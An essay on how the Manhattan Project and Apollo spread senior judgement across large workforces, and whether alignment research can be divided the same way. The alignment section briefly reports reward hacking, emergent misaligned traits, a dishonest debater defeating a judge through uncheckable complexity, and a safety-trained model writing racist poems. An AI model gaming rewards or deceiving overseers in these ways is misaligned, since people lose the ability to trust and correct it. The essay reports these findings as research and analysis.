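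The uranium gun needed much less senior attention. A single group, with help from other divisions, designed the weapon and tested its parts, and the military used it without a full test. Fermi and Parsons became Oppenheimer's associate directors, Fermi for research and theory and Parsons for engineering and delivery.

### Who kept the implosion programme together

By mid-1944 the Governing Board had too much to do, so Oppenheimer replaced it with an administrative board and a technical board. The technical board proved too slow as the deadline approached. Nobody formally abolished it, but its members stopped meeting and specialised committees took over. One dealt with detonators, another with the experiments on uranium metal, and another planned how to use the weapon in combat.

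The most powerful committee was "Cowpuncher", which first met in March 1945 "to ride herd on" the implosion programme. Allison chaired it, and the other members were Bacher, Kistiakowsky, Parsons, Rowe and Charles Lauritsen, who led the rocket group at the California Institute of Technology. Twice a month the committee published a report on the progress of each group's experiments, the schedules of the machine shops and the delivery of parts. These reports let six people see whether a late component was about to delay an experiment in another division, without supervising either group themselves.

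These reviews also required somebody to end promising work. In April 1945 the laboratory froze the design of the implosion bomb and dropped the alternatives, though the Californian group continued a reserve programme. It successfully tested the bomb in the New Mexico desert in July, less than a year after the reorganisation.

### Work divided into simple steps

The calculations for implosion were too long for the theorists to do themselves, and an approximate hand method gave results that nobody could interpret. The laboratory had recently acquired IBM punched-card machines to calculate the critical masses of oddly shaped pieces, and in the spring of 1944 the theorists set up the implosion equations on them. The machines suited the work because the calculation consisted of many simple steps.

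Feynman later described how a room of human computers, most of them women, tried out such a procedure before the machines arrived. Each person did one operation, such as cubing the number on a card, and passed the card to the next. Together they worked as fast as the theorists expected the machines to, but they got tired. The theorists chose the equations, divided them into steps and interpreted the answer. Each computer only had to get their own step right, and someone else could check that step by repeating it.

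Young soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment ran the IBM machines, at first without being told what the calculations were for. Feynman recalled that they completed three problems in nine months, and that after Oppenheimer got permission to explain the purpose to them, they completed nine in three months and invented better procedures. Some of that improvement may have had other causes, since Feynman had just taken charge and the soldiers were by then well practised, but people who know what a calculation is for can look for a quicker way to do it.

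The army went further in dividing up the work at Oak Ridge, where the plants separated the rare form of uranium that the gun bomb needed. One plant used machines called calutrons, which sent uranium through a magnetic field where the lighter atoms followed a slightly different path from the heavier ones. Most of the operators were young women from the surrounding area, often straight from high school. They did not know what the machines were making, but they watched dials, turned knobs to keep the readings within set limits, and called a supervisor if they couldn't.

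Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who ran the district under Groves, later wrote that these operators produced more than the scientists who had developed the machines. Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who had invented the calutron, doubted this, so he and Nichols held a contest, which the scientists lost. The usual explanation is that the scientists stopped to investigate every small change in a reading, while the operators simply corrected it. Even if the story is exaggerated, it shows how well the physicists had prepared the task by working out in advance which readings meant good production. An operator could see at once whether she was doing well and when she needed help, so one expert could support a very large number of operators, as Garicano's model predicts for routine work.

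### Secrecy and people who did not fit the plan

Secrecy caused the most trouble between sites. In June 1943 the army allowed certain people at Los Alamos to exchange information with the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, but only on listed subjects, such as the chemistry of plutonium. They could not discuss the design of weapons or of the reactors that would make plutonium. Los Alamos learned more or less by accident that another part of the project knew of uranium hydride, so the outside committee recommended more systematic contact.

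The uncertainty about deliveries was worse. The laboratory had to finish the bomb by the time there was enough material for one, but the delivery estimates it received in the summer of 1943 were vague and contradicted each other. The Governing Board complained that it could not make a sensible schedule and that delays were bound to follow. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the plants at Oak Ridge until November. Senior scientists could still judge the research, but they lacked the reliable delivery dates they needed to decide which parts were urgent.

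The machine shops had a different problem, which was keeping workers. Los Alamos recruited 219 machinists in November and December 1944, and by January a third of them had left. More than half of those who left had resigned, apparently because they had to leave their families behind and live in poor dormitories. Hawkins and colleagues add that the machinists saw the project as one war job among many, and that the shops largely lacked the cooperative spirit found elsewhere in the laboratory. Better housing might have kept many of them, even if nobody had explained the bomb to them. A second recruiting drive in February, with more careful selection and better facilities, lost fewer people.

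A senior scientist could also refuse work that the plan required. Teller's group was responsible for implosion theory, but he was more interested in the Super, a hydrogen bomb design that the laboratory had given a lower priority. Bethe later wrote that Teller declined to lead the detailed implosion calculations when the theoretical division was already short of people. Teller explained that Bethe wanted him to do a kind of detailed calculation he was not particularly good at, while he wanted to pursue the hydrogen bomb and other new ideas.

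The official history does not mention a refusal. It records that in June 1944 Rudolf Peierls took over the implosion group and that Teller formed an independent group outside the division. Hawkins warns in his preface that an official record has to leave out much that depends on personality, so this omission is only weak evidence against Bethe's account.

Peierls, a member of the British mission, had worked on the theory of the bomb in Britain before he came to Los Alamos. His group also took full responsibility for the implosion calculations on the IBM machines. Teller remained at the laboratory, and his work on the Super later became part of Fermi's division. Oppenheimer could let Teller pursue it because the laboratory had another senior theorist ready to take over the implosion work.

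## How Apollo spread senior judgement across government and industry

The army had brought the bomb's designers together in one laboratory, where a division leader could follow an experiment by going to a meeting. Apollo's engineers worked in factories and government centres across the United States, and most worked for private companies. Managers at the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), the civilian space agency, therefore had to judge work in factories they didn't run. NASA was less than three years old in May 1961, when President John F. Kennedy called for it to land an American on the Moon by the end of the decade.

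### Eleven contractor employees for each of NASA's own

Between 1960 and 1965 NASA's own staff more than tripled, while its contractors' staff grew tenfold. These ratios are calculated from the headcounts in the table, which come from *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976).

| June | NASA staff | Contractor staff | Contractor staff per NASA employee | Contractor scientists and engineers per NASA one |
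|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 10,200 | 36,500 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 1961 | 17,500 | 57,500 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 1962 | 23,700 | 115,500 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 1963 | 29,900 | 218,400 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| 1964 | 32,500 | 347,100 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| 1965 | 34,300 | 376,700 | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| 1966 | 36,000 | 360,000 | 10.0 | 5.4 |

These figures cover the whole agency. In 1965 only about 69 per cent of the total workforce, roughly 285,000 people, worked on manned spaceflight, and some of those worked on Gemini, the two-man programme before Apollo. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives the same contractor numbers as if everyone had been working on Apollo.

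The last column better shows how thinly NASA spread its technical judgement, because factory foremen could check much of the other contractor employees' work. *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (Levine, 1982) puts the 1960 ratio at 1.5, but its own table gives 2.1. Its breakdown for June 1964 shows a higher ratio in manned spaceflight, about eight to one, with 44,900 scientists and engineers outside NASA and 5,450 inside it.

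The contractors' engineers had supervisors in their own companies, and it was illegal for NASA employees to supervise them directly, so eight was not a NASA engineer's span of control. NASA's engineers wrote the requirements and judged the designs and the finished parts. An aircraft company already had chief engineers, middle-level supervisors and workshops, so a contract brought NASA a working hierarchy rather than a crowd of juniors. In the growth model, this counts as lateral entry by whole organisations. In the three years from June 1961, the contractor workforce grew sixfold, while NASA's own staff nearly doubled.

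NASA still needed people who could tell whether a contractor's work was good. In 1960 its leaders decided that its field centres should keep enough skill to conceive projects, write specifications and supervise contractors. In 1964, 38 per cent of NASA's employees were scientists or engineers, compared with 20 per cent of its contractors' employees. The contracts also created work for NASA, which handled about 44,000 procurement actions in 1960 and nearly seven times as many five years later, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*.

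### Where the senior managers came from

NASA began in October 1958 with about 8,000 people from an older aeronautics agency. That agency had done nearly all its research itself and had little experience of large projects, so NASA had good researchers but few people who had managed anything like Apollo.

The rocket engineers came from the army. NASA asked for part of Wernher von Braun's missile organisation in late 1958 and got the whole team about a year later, along with the Saturn rocket it was developing. The team became the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama. Its laboratories could build anything from small prototypes to complete Redstone missiles, according to *The Center in the Saturn Years*, and its contract managers had already directed missile development. Engineers who had built missiles were well placed to spot a contractor's weak design or poor weld.

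The spacecraft managers came largely from the Space Task Group, which ran Mercury, NASA's first programme to put a man in space. American Spacecraft's *Personnel Growth* shows that the group had 45 people in October 1958, 35 of them scientists or engineers. By June 1963, when it had become the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, it had 3,345 people, only 1,514 of them scientists or engineers. The original members had more than four years' experience by then, but newcomers outnumbered them many times over.

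Most of the scientists and engineers NASA hired had already worked elsewhere. In 1961–62, 40 per cent came from other parts of the federal government, 32 per cent from industry and 24 per cent from colleges and universities. Two years later, industry had become the largest source, at 41 per cent.

Apollo's overall managers came from the air force's missile projects. George Mueller, who took charge of manned spaceflight in September 1963, had worked at Space Technology Laboratories, the company that directed the engineering of the Minuteman missile. Mueller wanted Samuel Phillips, the air force's director of Minuteman, for Apollo, according to an air force account published by DVIDS, a military media service. Phillips became Apollo's programme director in 1964. Mueller brought in dozens of other air force managers to work under him, as Lichtgarn reports in a review of *The Secret of Apollo*.

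These officers were usually on loan for three years. NASA had 77 people on loan from the armed services at the end of 1960 and 323 at the end of 1966. The number fell once NASA had enough experienced managers of its own. NASA reimbursed the services for the officers' pay, but many officers resigned at the end of the loan to work in industry, so the services lost people they had spent years training.

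Keeping senior staff required higher pay. NASA's predecessor had lost more than 250 experienced employees between January 1955 and early 1960, with a median of 11 years' service. Congress let NASA's administrator fill up to 260 posts outside the normal civil service rules, and raised the limit to 425 in October 1961. James Webb, the administrator from 1961 to 1968, asked unsuccessfully for 750 but found other ways to create senior posts. Levine concludes that NASA's success in using these posts depended mostly on whether Congress was willing to raise salaries.

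### An office in Washington with copies at the centres

Phillips ran the Apollo Program Office at NASA's headquarters in Washington. Its five offices handled programme control (budgets and schedules), systems engineering, testing, reliability and quality, and flight operations. The centres in Houston and Huntsville and the launch centre in Florida each set up the same five offices for their own part of Apollo.

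These matching offices let an engineer in Washington who was worried about a test in Houston ring the person there who did the same job, instead of going through Phillips and the centre's director. Phillips and the directors had to deal only with problems that the two couldn't settle. The drawback was that people at the centres had to satisfy both their own director and a counterpart in Washington. Webb thought the arrangement was still worth it. In his foreword to Levine's book, he listed "one man, one boss" among the management rules that don't work in a large research and development organisation.

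Webb also wrote that he and his deputies had tried to "spread our most difficult problems over the largest possible number of able minds". They gave wide authority to centre directors and project managers, but chose people they had tested or already knew. Such trust saves much checking, but senior people take years to learn whom they can trust.

NASA found outside checks harder to arrange. Webb hired General Electric to give headquarters its own technical specialists, and the contract eventually called for almost 1,000 people. More than half of them designed and assembled equipment for testing the spacecraft before launch. The others went to the centres and to contractors' factories, where they were not always welcome. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* recounts that the Apollo manager in Houston warned the company, in capital letters, to do nothing without a work order from his office.

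The historian Johnson, in *The Secret of Apollo*, credits Mueller and Phillips with reforming Apollo's management, according to a review published by NASA (2013). They brought in air force methods, including the Program Evaluation and Review Technique for planning schedules and a method for controlling design changes.

### A hundred wires between rocket and spacecraft

An interface is the place where two parts meet, such as the joint and wiring between a rocket and the spacecraft on top of it. If 50 engineers work on each side and any of them may need to consult anyone on the other, there are 2,500 pairs who might need to talk. Once both sides agree on a document that fixes the size of the joint, the purpose of each wire and the loads each part must bear, most engineers need only check their own work against it.

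NASA divided these documents into levels. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch facilities, explains that a level A document covered an interface between two centres, such as the one between Houston's command module, which carried the crew, and the Florida centre's service tower. A level B document covered an interface within one centre's responsibility. The centres had to prepare a revision note for any change that affected performance, cost or schedule, so an engineer couldn't make such a change without informing the other companies it affected.

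The method works only if somebody first makes the interface simple. George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme in Houston from 1967, says in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that only about 100 wires joined the Saturn rocket to the Apollo spacecraft, and most of them were for detecting emergencies. In an emergency the rocket could signal the spacecraft to fire its escape motor, but the spacecraft's own batteries supplied the power. One person could understand the whole interface and work out how a change on either side would affect the other.

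Low guessed that ten times as many wires would have needed a hundred times as many people, or perhaps a thousand. If people had to check how each wire might affect every other, the work would grow about a hundredfold, because a hundred wires make 4,950 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. Good task decomposition therefore saved a lot of senior time later, but experienced designers had to do it early, while they could still change both sides.

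### Reviews and tests

Senior engineers also saved time by reviewing a contractor's work at fixed points instead of following it throughout. At a critical design review, they checked the detailed design before the contractor committed to building it. Apollo Explorer's chronology records such a review of the Block II command and service modules, the version intended for the Moon, on 6–17 December 1965 at North American Aviation's factory in Downey, California.

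Such a review takes senior people away from other work for up to 12 days, and it can cover only the drawings that exist. Two days after this one ended, Mueller complained to North American's president that the company had agreed to meet the Block II dates for design reviews and drawings but had then neglected the engineering, which was months behind.

Tests allowed less senior people to do much of the checking. Low called the depth and breadth of testing the single most important reason for the spacecraft's reliability. Before installing a component, technicians shook it and exposed it to heat and cold. The test settings had to be harsh enough to reveal a bad solder joint without damaging a sound one. Experienced engineers chose them, partly from what they had learned on Gemini, and others could then apply them thousands of times.

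| Test | Kinds of component | Tests run | Components that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 166 | 11,447 | 5% |
| Heat and cold | 127 | 3,685 | 10.3% |

All these components had otherwise been ready to install. Most of the failures were electrical, and just over a quarter were mechanical. The tests sometimes also revealed a design fault, because testing many copies can catch a marginal weakness that a single test misses.

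Handing work to contractors also left senior engineers with less hands-on practice. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* describes how NASA's engineers at the Florida launch site once operated the launch equipment themselves, but became managers as contractors took over more of this work from early 1965. Launch officials found Douglas Aircraft uncooperative, while Douglas, used to broad guidelines from the air force, resented their interference. An engineer who no longer operates the equipment has more time to oversee others, but may eventually become a worse judge of their work.

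### Who could change a design

Reviews and tests provide much less assurance about a design if engineers keep changing it afterwards. Configuration control means keeping an exact record of the approved design and requiring a named board to approve any change. Phillips set out the rules in a May 1964 manual that followed air force procedures. Before then, headquarters had only limited control over decisions about design changes.

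The boards let senior engineers concentrate on proposed changes instead of repeatedly checking the whole spacecraft. They also slowed down good changes along with bad ones and required a lot of paperwork. The boards depended on companies reporting every change, and Phillips soon found that one of the largest contractors wasn't following the agreed procedures.

### Von Braun's Monday notes

Von Braun kept in touch with his centre much more simply, through weekly notes. He had sent one of his German colleagues to the launch site in Florida and missed hearing from him, so he asked him for a note each week. He found it useful and, according to Tompkins's *Secrets of Apollo Success*, asked 24 of his top managers to send him a page about their problems every Monday morning.

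Von Braun warned that he would return anything longer than a page. He ticked and underlined passages and wrote questions in the margins. American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn* describes his response to a result from tests of the J-2 engine, which was used on the S-II rocket stage. He asked whether the result would allow a lower pressure in the stage's hydrogen tank, and what the people working on the S-II were actually doing. Someone who read about both the engine and the stage could notice a connection that the manager of either one might have missed.

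If each page took five minutes to read, von Braun spent two hours a week reading the 24 managers' one-page notes. Half-hour meetings with the same managers would have taken 12 hours. The notes also let him read each manager's own account without waiting for someone in between to summarise it.

But the notes could contain only what the managers had noticed and were willing to admit, and a one-page limit makes it easy to leave out bad news. *Silent Dissent*, Hyde's dissertation on the notes, mentions that some scholars distinguish the "Monday notes" that worked during Apollo from the "weekly notes" that stopped working afterwards. If they are right, the format alone was not enough. Managers also had to believe that reporting a problem would bring help, and von Braun had to know enough engineering to ask a useful question.

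### North American Aviation in 1965

North American Aviation had the contracts for the command and service modules and for the S-II, the second stage of the Moon rocket. By late 1965 both programmes were behind schedule and over budget. Phillips took a team of people who already knew the two programmes well to the company from 22 November to 6 December. They divided into groups to examine planning, contracts, engineering, manufacturing and quality.

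The *Phillips Report* (Phillips, 1965) was scathing about North American. The company had rescheduled the first all-systems firing of the S-II five times, delaying it by more than a year, and its cost estimate for ten stages had more than tripled. On the command and service modules, NASA had cancelled seven test and flight articles to ease the schedule, but important deliveries had still slipped by more than six months. NASA's inspectors were finding many defects that the company's own inspectors had missed.

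Phillips believed that the North American division responsible had too many people, and that fewer could do the job better. Engineering, manufacturing and quality control were spread across too many departments and layers, which made it hard to hold anyone responsible for a late drawing. Each programme manager directly controlled less than half of the labour that went into his programme. Departments wrote their own schedules, which didn't always fit together, and when they fell behind, they changed the plan to match.

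The programme managers were senior, but they didn't have enough authority to direct the work. This is a different problem from a shortage of experienced people, although either can make a large organisation produce little. Mueller seems to have thought North American also had the wrong people in some senior posts. He urged its president to move out senior staff who weren't contributing, and to make individuals responsible for defined packages of work with their own budgets.

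The case also shows that NASA could be slow to act on a failure it could see. Mueller wrote that North American had spent four and a half years and more than half a billion dollars on the S-II without firing a stage with flight systems in operation. He had discussed the warning signs with the company's president more than a year earlier and regretted not insisting on action then. NASA was relying on North American for the Moon landing and couldn't easily move the work to another company.

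The findings didn't reach everyone in the government who needed them, either. After the Apollo 1 fire, it emerged that Webb had apparently not known the report existed, according to the introduction NASA now publishes with it. A Senate committee heard about the company's problems during its hearings on the fire, according to an extract from its report published by NASA (1968).

### The Apollo 1 fire

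On 27 January 1967 a fire broke out in a command module during a launch rehearsal in Florida and killed the three astronauts inside, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. The cabin contained pure oxygen under pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. NASA hadn't classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket was unfuelled.

Phillips's review had little direct bearing on the Apollo 1 fire, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a Senate memo about the review. Phillips's team was investigating why the work was late and expensive. It found poor workmanship, but North American could have met every deadline and still delivered a spacecraft that was dangerous to test in pure oxygen.

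The Apollo 1 fire exposed a weakness in relying on change boards and managers' notes to direct senior attention. The boards examine proposed changes, and the notes cover problems managers have noticed. NASA had used pure oxygen in its spacecraft since Mercury, so nobody had to propose a change to keep using it, and years without a fatal fire had made it look safe. To catch such a danger, an experienced person needs time to question things that nobody has raised.

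### Low's change board

Low became the spacecraft programme manager after the fire. From June 1967, his Configuration Control Board handled significant hardware changes, every hardware change after a spacecraft had left the factory, and any computer program or crew procedure that could affect a schedule or mission. Lower panels handled minor hardware changes early in development and the other programs and procedures.

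Low chaired the board and made the final decisions. The heads of the Houston centre's main technical departments and the contractors' programme managers sat with him, so he could first hear from the people who built the spacecraft, flew it and looked after the astronauts' health. Low presumed that any change was undesirable, because even a simple one made earlier tests and flights a less reliable guide to how the spacecraft would perform.

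| Low's board, June 1967 to July 1969 | Number |
|---|---|
| Meetings | 90 |
| Changes considered | 1,697 |
| Changes approved | 1,341 |
| Changes rejected | 356 |

The board met between three and four times a month, considered about 19 changes at each meeting and approved 79 per cent of them. Low explains that it rejected so few because others had screened the proposals first and sent on only those they thought essential for flight safety. He doesn't say how many proposals never reached the board, so these figures don't show how strict the whole system was.

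Low doesn't give the length of the meetings either, but an example shows why the screening mattered. If each meeting lasted six hours and 12 people attended, each change would get about 19 minutes, and the 90 meetings would take 6,480 hours of senior people's time, or nearly four hours per change. If four times as many proposals had reached the board, each meeting would have had to last 24 hours to give every proposal the same attention, or the board would have had to decide each one in under five minutes.

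The board's dozen senior people were still willing to spend time on small things. Low says they reviewed a small piece of plastic for the inside of an astronaut's pen in as much technical detail as the new hatch that NASA introduced after the fire. A change that looks trivial to the person proposing it may matter to someone who knows a different part of the spacecraft, and the board's job was to bring those people together.

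After Apollo 11, Low found few, if any, decisions that he would have made differently. But he was judging his own board after a great success, and changes that it wrongly rejected would have left little trace. The approved designs also had many faults. His figures for the five crewed flights from Apollo 7 to Apollo 11 add up to 116 anomalies in the two spacecraft, the command and service module and the lunar module. All five flights met their objectives, partly because the designers had duplicated many systems in case one failed.

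Engineers had to explain each anomaly before the next flight, usually in about six weeks. On Apollo 10, the temperature of a fuel cell began to swing in lunar orbit and set off an alarm. NASA, North American and the cell's maker, Pratt & Whitney, analysed the system and ran a complete cell on the ground. They showed that the swings would never grow larger than those on Apollo 10 and devised a procedure to stop them. Low thought the same problem might have taken a year or more as a research assignment. The engineers already knew which question they had to answer, and they could check their answer by running a fuel cell.

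## Whether alignment research can be divided and reviewed as the bomb and the Moon landing were

At Los Alamos and in Apollo, the judgement of a few senior people guided a very large workforce. The table compares both projects with technical alignment research in 2026.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of senior people | Universities, industry and other war work | The army's rocket team, air force missile projects, contractors | Mostly people who learned the work in the field, plus some from machine learning and mathematics |
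| Levels | Four at Los Alamos, from Oppenheimer to the members of a group | Five or more, from Washington to a contractor's workshop | Two or three in most teams |
| Share of staff doing open-ended research | A small minority | Very small, since most engineers worked to written requirements | Large, though nobody has counted |
| How they divided the work | By quantity to measure, by component and by step of a calculation | By part of the vehicle, with a document for each interface | By research agenda, then by experiment |
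| How they tested success | Comparing measurements with predictions, then exploding a bomb | Testing components, then flying | Scoring present-day models and asking experts |

Nearly everyone on the two programmes was building, operating or testing something that a few others had already specified. Four things made it possible to specify so much:

- a stock of senior people whom somebody else had already trained
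- a theory that most of them accepted, which told them what they had to find out or build
- parts that people could work on separately
- tests whose results didn't depend on an expert's opinion.

Alignment research meets these conditions unevenly. Evaluations, which measure what existing models do, come closest to meeting them, and new theory is furthest away.

### Agreed theory

The physicists at Los Alamos didn't know whether a bomb would work, but they agreed on what they had to find out. One reader of Chris van Merwijk's *Manhattan project for aligned AI* reduced the uranium bomb to two unknown numbers, which were how much uranium-235 it needed and how fast the plants could separate it. If a bomb needs 50 kilograms and the plants separate 25 kilograms a year, the material will be ready in two years. Early estimates of the critical mass varied by a factor of ten, so by this reader's reckoning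 the wait could have been one to ten years. The calculation leaves out most of the engineering and all the problems with plutonium, but it shows why the physicists knew which measurements mattered.

Nobody can do such a calculation for alignment. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) before he co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that combines alignment theory with experiments. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that the field has core concepts, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. But he thinks all these concepts have "holes and gaps" that those of older sciences don't. He is hopeful about filling some of them, because the field is at most 25 years old and hardly anybody worked in it for much of that time.

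Research on models' personas, meaning groups of traits that tend to occur together, shows how a lack of theory limits the division of labour. When researchers trained a model on computer code with hidden security flaws, it also began to express admiration for dictators. An able junior can repeat that experiment on other models, vary the training data and count the results. But no theory predicts which other traits will change, or whether the link between traits will survive in a much more capable model. Theorists at Los Alamos could combine separate groups' measurements to predict a critical mass, but nobody yet knows how to combine the results that many juniors would produce by measuring personas.

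The lack of theory is less of a problem for evaluations, because a team can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack without knowing why it does. It becomes a problem when someone tries to work out what the result implies for the next model.

### Why more leaders may not save time

Nate Soares of MIRI argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that making a highly skilled team four times as large doesn't let it finish in about a quarter of the time. He listed five people with their own research programmes, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and saw almost no overlap between the programmes. He says that new people with enough vision to lead set off in new directions. Soares thinks this is healthy and that many fields began this way. In his view, the range of possible ideas is enormous, few people have an intuition worth following, and two people who do will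 rarely have the same one. He tried several ways of getting leaders to work in the same direction and failed, but said others might succeed.

Soares gives a toy model in which every leader's approach would work, but only after 30 years of study. The first success then comes 30 years after the first leader started, whether the field has one leader or a hundred. He guesses that research partners and operations staff could make a leader about twice as fast, which would cut the wait to 15 years.

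He adds that in practice some approaches take longer than others, so extra leaders save some time. Suppose each approach is equally likely to take 20, 30 or 40 years, and all the leaders start together. The middle column of the table gives the average time until the fastest one finishes. The last column assumes instead that each approach has a 10 per cent chance of working.

| Leaders | Average wait, if every approach works | Chance that at least one works, if each has a 10% chance |
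|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 10% |
| 2 | 25.6 years | 19% |
| 4 | 22.1 years | 34% |
| 8 | 20.4 years | 57% |

Going from four leaders to eight saves less than two years but adds 23 percentage points to the chance of success. Soares's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that more leaders would save much time, but a much weaker reason to stop looking for them. Kidd wanted more teams working in parallel partly to get approaches that wouldn't all fail for the same reason, and the last column assumes that they don't. If all eight leaders relied on evidence from today's models, and that evidence didn't apply to more capable ones, all eight would fail.

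Saving time matters more when there is a deadline. Irving thinks superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will most likely arrive within two or three years. If he is right, a lead whose approach would take 20 years adds almost nothing, however good the approach is, and the field needs leads whose approaches could produce results quickly.

### Work that already runs in teams

All five of Soares's examples lead their own research programmes. MATS would call most such people Connectors, and they are the least likely to fit into somebody else's plan. Soares's argument applies much less to Iterators, who make up most of the field. Kidd made a similar distinction in his memo, calling research contributors a serial bottleneck, because adding them speeds up one agenda, and leads a parallel one, because adding them lets the field pursue several agendas at once.

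Irving and others hoped to supervise very capable AI systems by having two of them debate a question in front of a judge. At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who tested the idea on people. Her debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She quickly found and fixed one flaw in the rules after another, until she reached one that nobody could fix. A dishonest debater could win by making an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere. Irving says the field still has no good solution. More debaters and judges might have exposed the problem sooner, but it is much less clear that they would have helped solve it.

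Resolution is a larger bet that research leaders can help one another. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, with a few research directors who each control direction and hiring in their own area. Its founders expect each area to provide knowledge that the others lack. For example, a theory of how models learn might show when in training to intervene, but not what behaviour to aim for. Research on supervising stronger models might identify that behaviour, but only if somebody understands what such models are likely to learn.

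Resolution's founders also point out that if superintelligence is three years away, separate organisations that share ideas every six months would have only six exchanges before it arrives, while people in one building could have one a week, or about 150. Soares's leaders might have worked together more if they had sat closer. But Resolution's structure fits part of his argument, since each director pursues their own direction and the founders hope that success in any one area will be enough. Resolution is too new to show whether the areas help one another.

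### Tests that don't need an expert

Kidd said that mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, might be an exception to his point that alignment has little "ground truth". The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposes that the US government create something like a jobs programme for this research, because the everyday work takes a lot of labour.

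One example shows why alignment research is hard to divide. OpenAI used its model GPT-4 to write an explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons, or basic units, in an older model, GPT-2. Each neuron could be explained separately, and a computer could score each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Only about 1,000 neurons, a third of 1 per cent, had an explanation that accounted for at least 80 per cent of what they did, and OpenAI's researchers found most of these neurons uninteresting. The interesting ones tended to do several jobs at once. A neuron may therefore be the wrong unit to explain, and good scores for individual explanations can't show that. Somebody has to understand the whole problem well enough to suggest a better way of dividing it.

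An evaluation can likewise give a clear result but miss a serious problem. At Google DeepMind in about 2022, Irving worked on Sparrow, a model that answered factual questions and had learned fairly well to avoid racist statements. The team then trained it to write poetry. Its factual answers remained acceptable, but it readily wrote racist poems. Any junior researcher could have scored the factual answers correctly, but it was harder to think of asking for a poem.

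A computer can check a formal proof, and Irving expects this to make theory easier to automate than experiments. But the computer checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Resolution's founders write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that their theories will simplify reality too much for even a formal proof ever to bring full confidence. Irving says nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that the ways AI companies use models to supervise models will keep working as the models get stronger.

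Los Alamos and Apollo could also run full tests beforehand. The physicists exploded a bomb in the desert before the army used one like it, and astronauts orbited the Moon before anybody landed on it. Irving thinks alignment may not allow such tests, since a superintelligent system may behave differently from any system tested so far. Researchers at AI companies generally put more trust in their experience with current models. Irving recalls disagreeing about this at OpenAI in about 2018 with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, who expected a model that had learned good behaviour to keep it as it grew. Senior people in the field still disagree about how much a successful test proves.

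### Whom an administrator should believe

When tests leave this much room for opinion, research funders have to decide whose opinion to trust. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, had this problem with the bomb. The physicists who told him it was urgent also wanted him to fund their work, and nuclear fission was so new that there were hardly any independent experts. He added engineers to a committee reviewing the physics, hoping for realistic estimates, but the engineers refused to say how long a bomb would take or what it would cost. The physicist Arthur Compton then suggested three to five years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody on the committee objected. He was right about the time, but the project cost about $2 billion.

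Bush could at least wait for inexpensive experiments to show whether a chain reaction was possible, and both enthusiasts and sceptics would accept the results. An administrator in charge of alignment could order cheap experiments on current models, but the results would not convince people who doubt that current models are a guide to later ones. Hearing both sides may not help much either. Like the judge in Barnes's debates, the administrator would rely on each side to expose the other's mistakes, and in those debates there was sometimes a mistake that neither side could find.

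Funders can rely on things that are easier to check than the quality of the research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. That is little time to examine a research plan in depth, so the founders' records presumably counted for a lot. Of the total, $52 million depends on hiring progress and computing needs, both of which a foundation can verify without judging the research.

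### Recruiting people who are already senior

Bush recruited scientists instead of waiting for them to apply. He started with a handful of prominent ones, including the presidents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they brought in others. *Industrializing a small field*, an essay from August 2026, proposes that funders of AI safety do the same by deciding what research they need, finding people who do similar work, and asking what it would take for them to switch. The essay's example is a framework by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell for dealing with people who will cheat if they can get away with it. Researchers who study how to verify agreements about AI have adopted the framework, but the essay's author found no public sign that any safety funder had offered Aumann and Lindell money to do more.

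The author wants whole university groups to change their focus, as well as individual professors. This would help with supervision in a way that hiring one person doesn't, because a professor who brings five doctoral students and two experienced postdocs brings people who can already check one another's work, as the Princeton and Wisconsin groups could when they moved to Los Alamos. The professor would still have to learn which alignment questions matter, but nobody in alignment would have to teach the students how to run an experiment.

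The best evidence on whether established researchers would move into alignment research is the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI opened in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, for a total of £27 million, about £450,000 each. Grant recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information shape behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method that may make it easier to predict what kind of model it produces. *Industrializing a small field* adds that the fund supports several cryptographers, though only one of those grants is explicitly for verification.

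A second British funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has also funded teams from outside the field. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that software meets its specification, and in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics.

So senior people from other fields will work on alignment if they are offered money, and the Alignment Project needed only an open call to attract them. Whether they will do it well is still unknown, because AISI has not yet published results that would show it. Many may also return to their old subjects when the grants end. The scientists who moved to Los Alamos usually worked on the bomb full time, and the war kept them there, whereas a professor with a grant still has to lecture and run other projects.

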